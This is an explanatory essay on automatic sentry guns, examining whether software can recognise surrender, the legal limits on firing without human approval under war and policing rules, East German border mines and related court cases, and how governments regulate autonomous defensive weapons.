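Many failures happen before the person makes any gesture for the camera to detect. The person may not hear the challenge because of wind, a tractor or a thick hood, and soldiers may be temporarily deaf after shelling. Repeating the message helps if a truck was passing the first time, but not if the person is deaf. A flashing light might get a deaf person's attention without telling them what to do.

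Others will hear the message without understanding it. People at a border may well not speak the guards' language, and each added translation makes the message longer. The problem continues after someone surrenders. States tend to treat a prisoner's refusal to obey reasonable orders, such as an order to kneel, as a hostile act that ends protection. Someone who stays standing because they don't know the word for "kneel" has not refused, but software that checks only posture would not distinguish this from refusal.

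A wounded person may be unable to signal at all, and the law doesn't require it. Michael Cottier, a legal scholar quoted by the Case Matrix Network, writes that no particular signal is necessary when attackers can plainly see that someone is *hors de combat*. But a wounded man on the ground may look much like a sniper lying in wait. Watching for longer can help, since the wounded man may crawl or bleed and the sniper may raise a rifle. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that armies also have a duty to search for and treat the wounded, so the correct response may be to send a medic with an armed escort.

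A father carrying a small child can't raise both hands without putting the child down. Someone on crutches or holding up an injured friend has the same difficulty. Software that requires two raised arms would classify all of them as not complying, and it might misidentify the child as a pack or a weapon. An operator who saw the picture clearly would probably recognise the problem at once and could ask for a different gesture.

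A thermal camera works well in darkness, but thick fog and some kinds of smoke block its view. It also shows a white flag poorly, because cloth at the temperature of the night air may barely stand out from the background.

Distance makes even raised arms hard to detect. Suppose a thermal camera has 640 pixels across a two-degree field of view. At 2 km, each pixel covers about 11 cm, so an arm is roughly one pixel wide. At 200 metres, it is about nine pixels wide. A manufacturer can therefore truthfully claim that its gun detects a person at a distance where the software has almost no chance of detecting the position of their arms. A stronger zoom would help but would narrow the view.

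People also surrender in ways that a programmer may not expect. The ICRC lists raised hands, discarded weapons and a white flag, then adds "any other suitable fashion". The official commentary on Additional Protocol I accepts that a soldier caught by surprise may surrender by raising both arms while still carrying a weapon. A program that required empty hands would fail to recognise that surrender.

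States disagree about what a white flag means. French and Belgian manuals treat it as a sign of surrender, while the American manual treats it as a request to negotiate. The British manual also treats it as a request to negotiate, but acknowledges that individual soldiers and small groups use it to surrender. A programmer can't solve this problem by following one manual, because the person holding the flag may have learned another.

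The opposite mistake is to accept a false surrender. Article 37 of the protocol forbids perfidy, which includes killing, injuring or capturing an enemy after pretending to surrender or to be wounded. The ban exists partly because false surrenders make soldiers less willing to trust people who raise their hands.

Even people on the spot can find it hard to tell a fake surrender from a misunderstanding. At Goose Green, during the Falklands War of 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they took for a surrender. Enemy fire killed all three. The shots may have come from the soldiers who raised the flag, which would arguably have been treachery, or from others who hadn't seen it.

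A sentry gun has the advantage that it can keep someone with raised hands in view and at a safe distance while a patrol approaches from the side, so the surrender can be accepted without trusting the person completely. But if the person keeps walking towards the gun, their raised hands don't show whether they are a bomber or didn't understand the order to stop.

### How well can software do it?

No published test appears to measure how often an armed sentry system recognises surrender. The best available figures come from related tasks. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes software trained to sort video clips into fights, vandalism and normal behaviour. It correctly classified 94.3% of the clips set aside from the researchers' own collection, but 86.7% of 150 clips from a separate set of real surveillance footage.

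The same system included a weapon detector, which missed about 10% of the weapons in its test images. If the software never detects a person's rifle, it can't check whether they have obeyed a command to drop it. About 6% of the detector's alerts were false. On a border, a false alert could lead a sentry gun to order someone to drop a weapon they don't have, and then to record them as refusing.

A model's accuracy can fall sharply when the setting changes. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested a general-purpose image model, with no special training for the task, on military vehicles in videos from Ukraine. The model classified 81% and 88% correctly in two of the videos but only 45% in a third. The study was about how to find such failures and did not try to build the best possible classifier, so 45% is not the limit of current technology. But an army that tested its gun only in the first two settings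 would not have known that accuracy could fall so low in the third.

These figures probably understate how well software could do on an easy version of the task. Raised arms make a distinctive shape in a sharp, close picture, and a model trained to recognise them might well do better than 95%. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) argues that AI could learn basic signs of surrender, and shows software finding red crosses on the tents and trucks of a field hospital. Finding red crosses is much easier than recognising surrender, because a red cross is a standard symbol that people put there to be recognised.

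A high score could be misleading if the same volunteers appear in the training and test videos. The software may learn their builds and clothes and then do worse with strangers, who will be nearly everyone a sentry gun challenges. A good test would use new people at several distances, by day and by night, some of them limping or carrying children. It would report missed surrenders separately from false ones, because a missed surrender can lead the gun to kill someone who has given up, while a false one can let an attacker through.

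### What happens to 100 people?

Suppose a sentry gun challenges 100 people, one at a time, over several months. Twenty raise their hands. Thirty can't hear, understand or comply. Another 45 understand and either turn back or stand still, and five are attackers who keep coming. The software recognises 95% of raised hands and never classifies anything else as surrender.

The detector recognises 19 of the 20 surrenders. If the gun fires whenever the detector finds no surrender, it fires at 81 people: the one whose surrender was missed, all 30 who couldn't comply, the 45 who turned back or stood still, and the five attackers. Of these, 76 were not attacking, and a perfect detector would have spared only one of them.

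A sensible designer would add a condition, such as firing only at people who keep approaching. If 10 of the 30 keep walking because they haven't heard or understood, and the person whose raised hands the software missed also comes forward to surrender, the gun fires at 16 people.

| When the gun fires | People it fires at | Attackers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| It detects no surrender | 81 | 5 | 76 |
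| The same rule with a perfect detector | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| It detects no surrender and the person keeps approaching | 16 | 5 | 11 |

The numbers are invented, and an army at war would meet more attackers. But the example shows that better recognition can't make the first rule safe, because most of the people shot under it never made a gesture for the software to recognise. The rule is at fault because it treats the absence of a surrender as a reason to fire.

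If a human must approve each shot, the same errors mostly take up the operator's time. At two minutes each, 81 requests would take 2 hours and 42 minutes, spread over several months. The 16 requests under the narrower rule would take 32 minutes. The operator could still approve a bad shot. A runner can cover almost 500 metres in two minutes, so the software should put runners at the front of the queue.

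### Sparrow's argument

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, offered what he believed to be the first detailed study of the ethics of surrendering to autonomous weapons. The title comes from the film *RoboCop*, in which a robot gives a man 20 seconds to drop his gun and shoots him even though he has dropped it.

Sparrow assumes for the sake of argument that software can learn to distinguish soldiers from civilians in at least some settings. Recognising surrender is harder, in his view, because the software must also work out what people are doing and what they intend. Someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit, intends the enemy to notice, and intends the signal to be so plain that an enemy who missed it would be negligent. Since the signals vary between countries and kinds of unit, software has to infer these intentions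 from context.

Fake surrender makes this harder still. If a machine spared everyone who raised their hands, attackers could do so whenever it threatened them, then resume fighting after it had moved on. This trick would work less well against a sentry gun, which stays in place and normally sends its pictures to a control room.

Sparrow raises a subtler problem with machines that can't take prisoners. If a soldier surrenders to one and nobody comes to collect him, he may be entitled to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. If armies came to expect this, they might treat every surrender to a machine as fake, which Sparrow thinks would be disastrous. An army can largely avoid the problem by keeping a patrol near the fence, unless it bought the gun to replace its patrols.

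Sparrow considers three standards for how reliable the machine must be. It might have to do as well as soldiers actually do in combat, do as well as they would if they made every reasonable effort, or be nearly perfect. The roboticist Ronald Arkin defends the first standard in the wider debate about telling fighters from civilians, arguing that a machine that does better than real soldiers will save lives. Sparrow leaves the choice open, but argues that anyone who believes we owe something to each surrendering person should demand at least the second.

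He then examines four ways to avoid the problem. One is to require human permission, which he thinks would give up two main advantages of autonomous weapons, their speed and their ability to fight without communications. A wired gun facing people on foot usually loses little by requiring permission.

Another approach is to restrict what the weapon attacks, for instance to people who are actively shooting. They have clearly not surrendered, so the software wouldn't need to recognise surrender. Sparrow objects that enemies would stop firing when such a weapon was near. That would partly achieve a sentry gun's purpose, which is to protect a site, but an infiltrator who never fired could walk past it.

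Soldiers could also carry radio beacons that transmit an agreed surrender signal. Sparrow considers this plausible for ships and tanks but not for every infantryman, let alone for insurgents. *A Next-Generation Protective Emblem* (2024) makes a related proposal for a sign that would identify people who are not fighting. Machines could read it across several frequencies, and encryption would limit misuse. Neither would be much help to a refugee or a lost farmer, who would have no reason to own one.

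Sparrow prefers to limit autonomous weapons to settings where surrender is rare or easy to recognise. A tank crew, for example, usually surrenders by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and climbing out. He thinks recognition is hardest with infantry and irregular fighters in cities or jungle. A camera can see more on a cleared strip beside a fence than in a jungle, but the people in front of the gun are still on foot and have various reasons for being there.

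If none of these remedies works, Sparrow thinks much depends on how long the weapon acts without a human decision. He compares a weapon on a "tight leash" to a torpedo, which may take as long as 40 minutes to reach its target. If the target's crew surrenders during that time, their deaths are a tragedy but not a crime, because the person who fired had checked first. A weapon on a "long leash" may meet targets that nobody had in mind at launch.

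An operator who approves each shot has close control over a sentry gun, since the bullet arrives within seconds of the decision. A gun left to fire by itself for a month is under much looser control, even though it never leaves its tower. Whoever switched it on can't know who will approach, let alone whether they will have their hands up.

Sparrow sees two objections to the long leash. Estimating beforehand that the weapon will rarely hit surrendering people may not be a sufficient precaution, because nobody has checked whether the particular person it attacks is surrendering. The long leash might also breach the rule in article 40, depending on whether that rule requires armies to protect the chance to surrender or only forbids them to deny it deliberately. He says he is "conflicted" and reaches no firm conclusion.

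His argument about perception has dated. He expected recognising surrender to remain difficult for perhaps several decades, partly because computer vision was so weak, but it has improved greatly since. His points about context and deception have held up better. He says less about people who never signal, such as the 30 in the invented example, though they are a stronger argument against automatic fire than the difficulty of recognising surrender.

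### Can a machine afford to wait?

Other writers reply that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier. Trabucco, in *Beyond the Ban*, argues that autonomous weapons may eventually obey the law better than soldiers do in some combat situations. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) responds to the objection that these weapons can't recognise surrender. It acknowledges their real limitations, but presents the weapons as a further step towards less brutal warfare.

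Exhausted soldiers in combat do kill people who are trying to surrender, sometimes out of anger, and software has the advantage of not getting angry. But here too, the fair comparison for a sentry gun is with a calm operator at a screen.

Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that a machine can wait because it has no life to protect. A soldier facing someone who reaches into a coat may shoot out of fear of dying. A gun can hold fire until the person finishes the movement, and if they pull out a grenade, the army may lose only equipment. This advantage should make an army more willing to let a gun hold fire in doubtful cases.

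The argument leaves out the people behind the fence, who do have lives to protect. If an attacker is 50 metres from a barracks, waiting may endanger everyone inside. If the attacker is a kilometre away, waiting adds little danger, whether the guard is a machine or a soldier in a bunker. So how long the guard can wait depends mainly on how far the attacker is from anyone they could hurt.

The argument also does little to support automatic fire, because a gun that can safely wait to see what someone pulls out of a coat can usually wait for an operator too. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which Sparrow helped to found, takes this view in its *Working Paper #2* (2018). The paper proposes that an automatic system delay firing whenever a human has time to decide, and that no system ever attack people autonomously.

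Waiting usually improves the evidence too. After five minutes the farmer may have reached the pump, and the man on the ground may have called for help. An operator may also notice that someone has no real means of resisting. According to *The Rule of Surrender*, the law protects a person who is completely in an enemy's power, even if they have not offered to surrender or been physically seized. Lawyers could dispute whether this covers a man with a knife in open ground, a kilometre from an armoured tower, but he cannot hurt anybody yet.

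Surrender recognition is much safer when it is used to block a shot than when it is used to fire at anyone who doesn't appear to surrender. If a person raises their hands a second after the operator approves fire, the software could cancel the approval and ask the operator to look again. At 95% accuracy it would catch 19 of 20 such cases, and a false detection would delay the shot by a few seconds. An attacker could raise their hands to gain time, so the operator would need a way to approve the shot again. Such a system might not meet the standard of meaningful human control, but it would help correct the operator's mistakes without letting the software fire at people who never heard the challenge.

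## What does existing law say about firing at a person with no human approving?

Whether a sentry gun may lawfully shoot someone without human approval depends first on whether the shot is an act of war or of policing. In war, soldiers may attack enemy fighters because of who they are. In policing, which includes most border control, an officer may shoot to kill only because of what a particular person is about to do. A programmer can sometimes describe the enemy in advance, but can't know whether a person who approaches the gun will be about to kill someone.

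*Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017) addresses this question for sentry weapons. Brehm, a legal researcher at the Geneva Academy, found no rule of international law written specifically for autonomy in weapons, so the general rules on force apply. Brehm concludes that these rules allow some automatic fire in combat and almost none in policing.

### The same soldier in war and in peace

Suppose a soldier from the neighbouring country walks towards the fence with a rifle slung on his back. If the two countries are fighting, the guards may shoot him without waiting to see what he does, unless he is *hors de combat* (surrendering, captured or incapacitated). If they are at peace, the guards may shoot to kill only if he is about to kill or seriously injure someone and nothing less drastic would stop him. His uniform and rifle are evidence of what he might do, but they aren't enough on their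 own to show that he is about to attack.

The UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, adopted in 1990, are the main statement of the policing standard. They are not a treaty, but courts rely on them heavily, and they cover soldiers who do police work. They also require officers, before firing, to identify themselves and give a clear warning that they intend to shoot, with enough time for the person to respond. Officers may skip the warning if it would put them or others in serious danger, or if it would plainly be pointless.

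A loudspeaker can deliver such a warning, but a recording of only the word "stop" would not meet the standard because it doesn't make clear that a shot will follow. The exceptions are harder to automate because somebody has to judge whether the delay would endanger anyone. The warning is required in addition to a justification for the shot.

The European Court of Human Rights has applied this reasoning to people shot along the ceasefire line in Cyprus, where Greek Cypriot and Turkish forces have faced each other since 1974. In one case, a Cypriot guard was shot after crossing the line to greet his Turkish counterpart. Brehm reads these judgments as showing that the authorities must still assess each case when a person ignores a warning, appears to carry a weapon or wears the other side's uniform. A sentry gun programmed to fire at armed people who pass a line after two warnings would rely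 on such facts.

### When is a sentry gun taking part in a war?

The combat rules cover force that people use to help one side in a war by harming the other, a connection that lawyers call the belligerent nexus. A gun does not come under those rules merely because its owner is at war. If a commander switches on a gun to stop enemy troops from overrunning a base, its later shots are part of the fighting. But if a manager switches one on in peacetime to keep intruders out of a power station, war breaks out, and the gun shoots a man at the fence six months later, nobody has decided to attack an enemy. On Brehm's analysis, the policing rules still govern that shot.

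This prevents a government from coming under the looser rules of war by doing nothing. Someone has to decide that the gun is now being used in a war, and others can then ask that person to explain the decision.

Brehm applies similar reasoning to a border gun that shoots foreign soldiers in peacetime. Many lawyers think that even a brief use of force between two states can start an armed conflict. But on one view, which the ICRC shares, a mistaken use of force does not, because the state must have intended hostilities. On that view, the gun's mistaken shots would remain subject to the policing rules. The neighbouring army could still reasonably presume that the attack was deliberate, and may respond before the legal question is settled.

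Lawyers disagree about whether policing rules apply even during a war if soldiers control the scene well enough to make an arrest. Most of the experts at a 2012 ICRC meeting thought that the person's status, function or conduct decided which rules applied, so an enemy soldier would remain a target even if a patrol could easily capture him. Brehm gives more weight to control. The disagreement matters especially for sentry guns, because a post with floodlights, a patrol and twenty minutes' notice has far more control than most soldiers have in battle.

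Border guns may also fire into another country, where it is unclear whether victims can rely on the human rights treaties that bind the state operating the gun. The European Court of Human Rights has issued decisions on this that are hard to reconcile. In 2001 it held that people under NATO bombardment were outside the jurisdiction of the states bombing them, but in 2007 it treated people killed by fire from Turkish helicopters near the Iranian border as within Turkey's jurisdiction, regardless of their exact location. Brehm argues that constant surveillance combined with the power to shoot immediately gives a state enough control to owe duties to everyone within the gun's range. The customary right to life binds all states and is nearly identical to the treaty right, so much of this dispute is about whether a court will hear the victims' claims.

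### What bounding an attack means

Where the combat rules do apply, the people who decide on an attack must check its target, weigh the expected harm to civilians and cancel it if they learn that it would be unlawful. The timing of an attack is fairly obvious with a rifle, but not with a sentry gun that someone switches on in March and that fires in April.

Brehm describes two ways to define an attack by a sentry gun. The first follows the negotiators of Additional Protocol I, who reportedly considered that an attack with a mine occurs whenever the mine directly endangers a person. By the same reasoning, every detection by the gun could count as a separate attack. A human would then have to make the legal checks each time, which leaves little or no room for automatic fire. The second definition treats switching on the gun as the start of one attack on everybody it might shoot. This leaves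 more room for automatic fire, but the commander must then apply the rules to people who haven't arrived yet.

That is only possible if the attack has limits in space and time. The limit in space is the ground within reach of the gun and its sensors, and the limit in time is how long the gun may fire before a human looks at the situation again. Brehm also considers how a valid target is described, since "an object with the shape and heat of an enemy tank" allows far fewer mistakes than "an object shaped like a person".

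The time limit matters because the longer the gun stays on automatic fire, the more likely a harmless person is to enter the area it covers. Suppose a harmless person wanders into a strip of ground at random, once every ten days on average. If a commander switches the gun to automatic fire for two hours during an assault, the chance that at least one harmless person enters is about 0.8%, and the commander can plausibly say that only attackers were likely to be there. If the gun stays on for 30 days, the chance rises to about 95%, and that claim is no longer plausible. A real assault might also drive civilians into the strip, so even two hours could be too long without a check.

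The scholars whom Brehm discusses disagree about how much checking the law demands. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher accept that a human decision made well before the shot can be enough, and suggest that a machine could have an adjustable threshold for doubt. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti reply that nobody can settle in advance what will be reasonable, so a human must be able to use discretion throughout. Peter Margulies takes a position between them, allowing the weapon to choose targets within limits while people assess it frequently and adjust it. Brehm concludes, much as Margulies does, that human control over every attack must be continuous, or at least frequent and periodic.

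The rules are vague enough to support several of these readings. But Schmitt and Thurnher's position depends on planners being able to predict who will be present, which they can rarely do for long when a gun is aimed at people on foot. Sari's 2026 argument that the duty to check concerns the specific person under attack also favours a short time limit.

The law of war assumes that soldiers can choose not to fire, and a gun that fires without human approval would remove that choice even if it never broke the law. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) point out that the law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to. A soldier who sees a lost, frightened enemy conscript may lawfully shoot him, but may also decide not to. They argue that this human capacity to go beyond what the law requires is central to how war is regulated, and they therefore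 oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons would follow the rules better than people do.

An engineer could answer that restraint can be programmed too, for instance by making the gun ignore anyone who isn't holding a weapon. This would spare some people whom the law allows soldiers to kill. It wouldn't spare an armed conscript who plainly has no idea where he is, unless someone had anticipated that case. The argument's strength also depends on how often soldiers show such mercy, and a commander under attack may be more concerned about soldiers who use their discretion badly.

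### Why policing leaves almost no room

The central requirement of the policing rules is that the state must justify the shot by what this person was doing at that moment. Brehm calls this individuating force. Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that "pre-binding", or fixing the decision in advance, contradicts the duty to consider each individual. Brehm concludes that humans must be continuously and actively engaged each time force is used outside hostilities.

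Self-defence, one of the usual legal grounds for shooting, doesn't apply to a sentry gun because the gun has no life to protect. If no person is in danger, shooting an intruder can't be absolutely necessary, however aggressively they behave towards the sentry tower.

The rules on prisoners of war show that this requirement also applies during armed conflict. Under the Third Geneva Convention, firing at escaping prisoners is an extreme measure, and guards must always give a warning first. An authoritative 1960 commentary on the Convention says that even when a prisoner crosses a marked "death line" around the camp, "fire may not be opened automatically". The commentary was written with human guards in mind, but a gun programmed to shoot anyone who crosses the line would do exactly what it rules out.

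Brehm leaves open one narrow exception, from the former UN rapporteur Christof Heyns. Police might program a weapon to shoot a particular hostage-taker who will be exposed too briefly for a human sniper to react. People have already identified the individual and established the threat, and they supervise throughout, while the machine determines when to fire. This is very different from using a sentry gun against unknown people who may arrive later.

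Brehm also argues from dignity, citing court decisions against mandatory death sentences. In 1976 the US Supreme Court objected that such sentences treated offenders as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass". The comparison is imperfect, because a judge decides what someone deserves, while a guard who shoots an attacker is only trying to stop them. It fits best when a gun kills everyone who crosses a line, because death is then in effect a fixed penalty for crossing.

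### The "self-firing guns" of East Germany

Governments have already used devices that killed people at a border with no human approving the firing. From 1961 East Germany fortified its border with West Germany to stop its own citizens from leaving. Besides walls and guards, it installed mines and what Germans called *Selbstschussanlagen*, or self-firing systems. The device, the SM-70, was a mine fixed to the fence, though the name led many people to imagine automatic guns. Pressure on a tripwire completed an electrical circuit, and the charge threw fragments horizontally along the border, according to METIS's *SM-70*, an entry in a munitions database.

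East Germany denied that the mines existed. In March 1976 Michael Gartenschläger, a former East German prisoner living in the West, removed one from the fence to prove that they did, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an archive of the East German secret police. The archive also notes that the mines were mounted to scatter fragments into East German territory. They faced people trying to leave, although the former head of the border troops later described the minefields as a precaution against a NATO attack.

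After reunification, German courts convicted three senior East German leaders over deaths at the border. West German prosecutors had counted 264 deaths, and other estimates were much higher. The victims in the case were mostly very young, unarmed and no threat to anyone. The leaders argued that the killings had been lawful in East Germany at the time, so their punishment was retroactive. The European Court of Human Rights rejected that argument in *Case of Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001).

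The judges found that the mines and automatic-fire systems flagrantly infringed basic rights in East Germany's own constitution "in view of their automatic and indiscriminate effect". They found the same about the guards' orders to "annihilate" border violators and protect the border at all costs. The practice also breached the country's international duty to respect the right to life, and warning signs and fences did not make it lawful.

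The judges were deciding whether the convictions were retroactive, and they condemned the devices as part of a system for killing people who tried to leave. They did not rule that every automatic weapon at a border is unlawful. Nor does human approval make a shot lawful if the human has orders to kill anyone who crosses. In 1984, two guards shot a 20-year-old in the back as he climbed the Berlin Wall, and their superiors congratulated them.

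A sentry gun is most comparable to East Germany's tripwire weapons when it treats every human in a zone as an enemy, as Samsung's engineers reportedly programmed the SGR-A1 to do, because its camera then distinguishes little more than a tripwire would. The comparison weakens as the gun becomes more selective, and is weak for a gun that only alerts an operator. It also depends on the gun's purpose. East Germany was denying its people their right to leave, whereas a state keeping foreigners out has more freedom to control their movement, though no more freedom to kill them for moving.

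A later judgment is closer to the case of a well-meaning owner. Turkish forces had mined a military zone around their station to protect themselves, and a boy named Erkan Erol lost a leg when he followed his sheep into it. The zone had a fence with warning signs, and the villagers knew of the danger. Brehm explains that the European Court did not dispute the purpose of the mines, but held in 2006 that the fence and signs were clearly insufficient, especially on grazing land, and that Turkey had violated the boy's right to life.

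So the law does not completely forbid a zone in which weapons fire by themselves, but it requires the state to keep out everyone protected by law whom the weapon might hit. Warning signs are not enough, because they don't keep out children. Brehm notes that the judgment is a weak precedent in one respect, because the Court misidentified the treaty rules on mines that applied at the time.

### What the ban on mines covers

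The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 makes a distinction very similar to the one between a gun that fires by itself and a gun that needs human approval. It defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", which excludes a device that explodes only when a soldier presses a switch. The American Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, can be set off by a tripwire or by a soldier with a switch, and the convention bans only its use with a tripwire.

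The reason is that a soldier with a switch can see a child coming and choose not to detonate the mine, whereas a tripwire sets it off whether a child or an enemy touches it, often years after the war has ended. The states that joined the convention decided that fences, maps and promises to clear the mines later had not controlled this danger well enough. South Korea, Israel and the United States have not joined.

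The convention doesn't cover a sentry gun, even one that fires automatically, because a gun is not a munition that explodes when someone approaches. The convention's reasoning applies only partly to sentry guns. A gun can be designed not to fire at a sheep, can keep a recording and can be switched off from a distance, and it doesn't lie hidden in a field for decades. But it reaches much further than a mine. A gun with a range of 800 metres that can turn through a half-circle covers about one square kilometre, and someone may be inside that area without having stepped on a wire or seen a fence.

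States that still use mines have accepted limits in another treaty, Amended Protocol II to the CCW, including duties to record, mark and clear them. One rule covers devices like the Claymore, which throw fragments in a horizontal arc of less than 90 degrees. Soldiers may place them without the usual marking and fencing for at most 72 hours, provided they are close to the unit that laid them and military personnel watch the area to keep civilians out. The rule doesn't legally bind the user of a sentry gun, but it is a good model of a bounded attack. An army that left a sentry gun firing automatically for a month with nobody watching would be claiming far more freedom than states gave themselves with a much shorter-ranged weapon.

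### Three sites

The legal case for automatic fire is strongest in an empty military zone between hostile armies, at least while they are fighting. A commander who has cleared the ground, expects an assault and sets the gun to fire automatically for two hours has a serious argument that the combat rules allow this. The army would still need a way to recognise people who are *hors de combat*, and someone would have to stop the gun if the situation changed.

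The argument is much weaker on a quiet night in the same zone. Not everyone who enters has come to fight; some people who have crossed the Korean zone were defectors. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Brehm thinks there may be few places where the combat rules unquestionably apply to a sentry gun, even on a border between states that are technically still at war. If guards have time to call out to a lone walker and send a patrol, they should do so, and many lawyers would say the law requires it.

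The law is easier to apply at a border that refugees cross. Crossing without permission doesn't threaten anyone's life, so it can't justify lethal force, whether a human or a program fires. A gun set to fire at people who cross would therefore be unlawful even if it identified them perfectly. An officer may respond to an armed smuggler who starts shooting, because that smuggler is a threat.

In peacetime, the policing rules govern the use of force at a power plant. Keeping people out is a legitimate aim, but Brehm doubts that it could ever justify automatic killing. A nuclear plant is the hard case because a saboteur could endanger thousands of people. A guard who saw someone about to set off explosives beside the reactor could probably shoot to protect life. The gun's sensors, however, would show only that a person was in a forbidden area, and that person could be a protester or a contractor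 who took a wrong turn.

Brehm argues that rubber bullets or pepper spray, which the plant's owner might prefer, require essentially the same human control over each use. Such weapons can still kill, and holding someone at the fence may amount to detention, which has its own legal conditions. A less harmful weapon makes a mistake less serious, but the owner still has to justify using it on that particular person.

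### Who answers for a wrongful shot?

A gun can't owe legal duties or stand trial, so responsibility falls on people and institutions. The state is the clearest candidate, and it can be liable even if no individual has committed a crime. Some lawyers have doubted whether a state is always responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, because the human decision may be made far from the shot and long before it. Those doubts seem weak for a sentry gun, because the state's own forces chose the tower, set the mode and switched the gun on.

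Finding a guilty individual is harder. Suppose a captain, warned of a raid, switches a gun to automatic fire for the night, and it kills a farmer. The main war crimes of this kind require intent to kill a civilian, and the captain had none. The engineer who trained the software has never heard of the farm, and the general who approved the mode relied on the engineer's tests. Military law normally lets a court punish commanders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but the gun is not a subordinate and has committed no crime. A domestic court might convict somebody of negligent killing, or it might find that each was only slightly careless.

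The East German case shows that a person can be convicted of a killing without having fired the weapon. In the seven fatal incidents that the judgment lists for Fritz Streletz and Heinz Kessler, five of the victims were killed by mines, without any guard deciding to kill them. The German courts still convicted both men of intentional homicide as indirect principals, meaning people who commit a crime through others or through an organisation they control. The border orders could not have been given without their council's decisions, and both men knew that the orders would be obeyed and that fugitives had died. Streletz received a sentence of five and a half years, Kessler seven and a half, and the third leader, Egon Krenz, six and a half.

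This is a strong precedent against officials who set a gun to kill people for crossing a border. It is much weaker against the captain, who wanted to stop a raid. The gap in criminal responsibility therefore mainly concerns accidents.

If tests show that the software labels 1% of harmless people as hostile, and 1,000 harmless people pass each year, whoever switches on automatic fire can expect about ten wrongful shootings a year and cannot call the first one unforeseeable. Whether that makes them reckless or merely negligent depends on the country's law and on what precautions they took. A commander who leaves the setting unchanged after one farmer has died is in a much worse legal position than the captain was.

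Removing the person at the trigger may also shift blame to the people who ought to bear it. The European Court upheld the conviction of an East German border guard, identified as K.-H. W., on the same day it upheld the leaders' convictions. Pellonpää (2001), in *Case of K.-H. W. v. Germany*, dissented with one other judge, arguing that the reasons for upholding the leaders' convictions partly supported the opposite result for the guard. A sentry operator with orders to approve every target could raise a similar defence. An automatic gun has no such operator, so investigators have to start with whoever chose the setting.

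When state agents kill someone, human rights law requires the state to conduct an effective inquiry that can establish whether the force was justified. This duty continues during armed conflict. Brehm infers that a weapon whose decisions nobody can reconstruct violates the right to life for that reason alone. No court had gone that far, but the conclusion follows naturally from the duty to investigate. Rinaudo (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Victims' Rights*, likewise treats human control as a question about what victims are owed.

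A video would show what the person did, and a log would show which mode the gun was in and who had chosen it. Neither would necessarily explain why the software classified a walking stick as a rifle. These records also help only if the army releases them. Israel's control rooms reportedly film the ground that the Sentry Tech guns cover, but according to a 2010 report that Brehm cites, the army would not say how many people the guns had killed. Human rights courts can partly remedy such silence by drawing conclusions in the victim's favour when a government fails to provide a convincing explanation.

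## Where do governments allow firing without approval?

Dozens of governments own weapons that can fire without anyone approving the shot. They accept this because these weapons target incoming missiles, rockets and shells, and most campaigners against autonomous weapons have not opposed these defences. Governments disagree much more about weapons that fire at people.

### Missiles and shells

An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second and first seen 5 km away reaches the ship in about 17 seconds. Suppose a sailor takes three seconds to notice the alarm, five to judge whether it is real and one to press a button. The missile is then still 2.3 km away, so the sailor can just about approve the shot in time. If two missiles arrive together and the sailor deals with them in turn, the second approval comes after 18 seconds, which is too late. A missile three times as fast arrives in under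 six seconds, while the sailor is still judging whether the alarm is real.

A person would need about an hour to walk the same 5 km. A missile is also easier to judge than a person. Very little else at sea flies straight at a warship at that speed, and a missile has nobody on board and can't surrender. Bases on land also have little time to stop mortar shells, which may be in the air for less than half a minute. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defences that could fire by themselves under human supervision.

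The crew of an American warship can set its Phalanx gun to fire with or without an operator's approval. In manual mode, the gun finds and tracks a target and recommends firing, but an operator has to press the button. In automatic mode, it fires at any object that is, roughly, closing on the ship, moving at a speed within set limits and able to turn sharply enough to hit it. The gun does not check whether an aircraft is friendly. An operator in the ship's combat centre watches the gun and can make it hold fire, so the human is on the loop.

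The operator has little time to intervene. If the gun opens fire when a missile is 1.5 km away, only five seconds remain before impact. People therefore exercise most of their control earlier, when the captain decides that the danger justifies automatic mode and the crew makes sure friendly aircraft stay clear.

Automatic defensive weapons can still kill people. In October 1989 the American ship *El Paso* used its Phalanx to shoot down a target drone during an exercise. As the wreck fell, the gun still classified it as a threat and fired again. Rounds struck the bridge of another American ship, the *Iwo Jima*, killing an officer and injuring a sailor. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate *Jarrett*'s Phalanx fired at chaff, a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released as a decoy against an enemy missile. Several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

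On the *El Paso*, the gun was aiming at the kind of object it was built to destroy. Limiting automatic fire to objects restricts what the gun aims at, but someone still has to check what is behind the target. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 were a different kind of failure, in which the system misidentified its targets.

### The American directive

The United States has published unusually detailed rules on which weapons may fire by themselves, in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update in June and requires an annual review. The update is overdue, so the January 2023 version is still the one to go by. Congress might learn of a revision before the public does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the law requires the Pentagon to notify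 the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons for it.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that the phrase means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not the manual control that is often reported.

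A commander who clears the ground and sets a sentry gun to fire by itself for two hours is therefore exercising human judgment, even though nobody approves each shot. The directive does not define "appropriate", so it is unclear whether this level of judgment qualifies.

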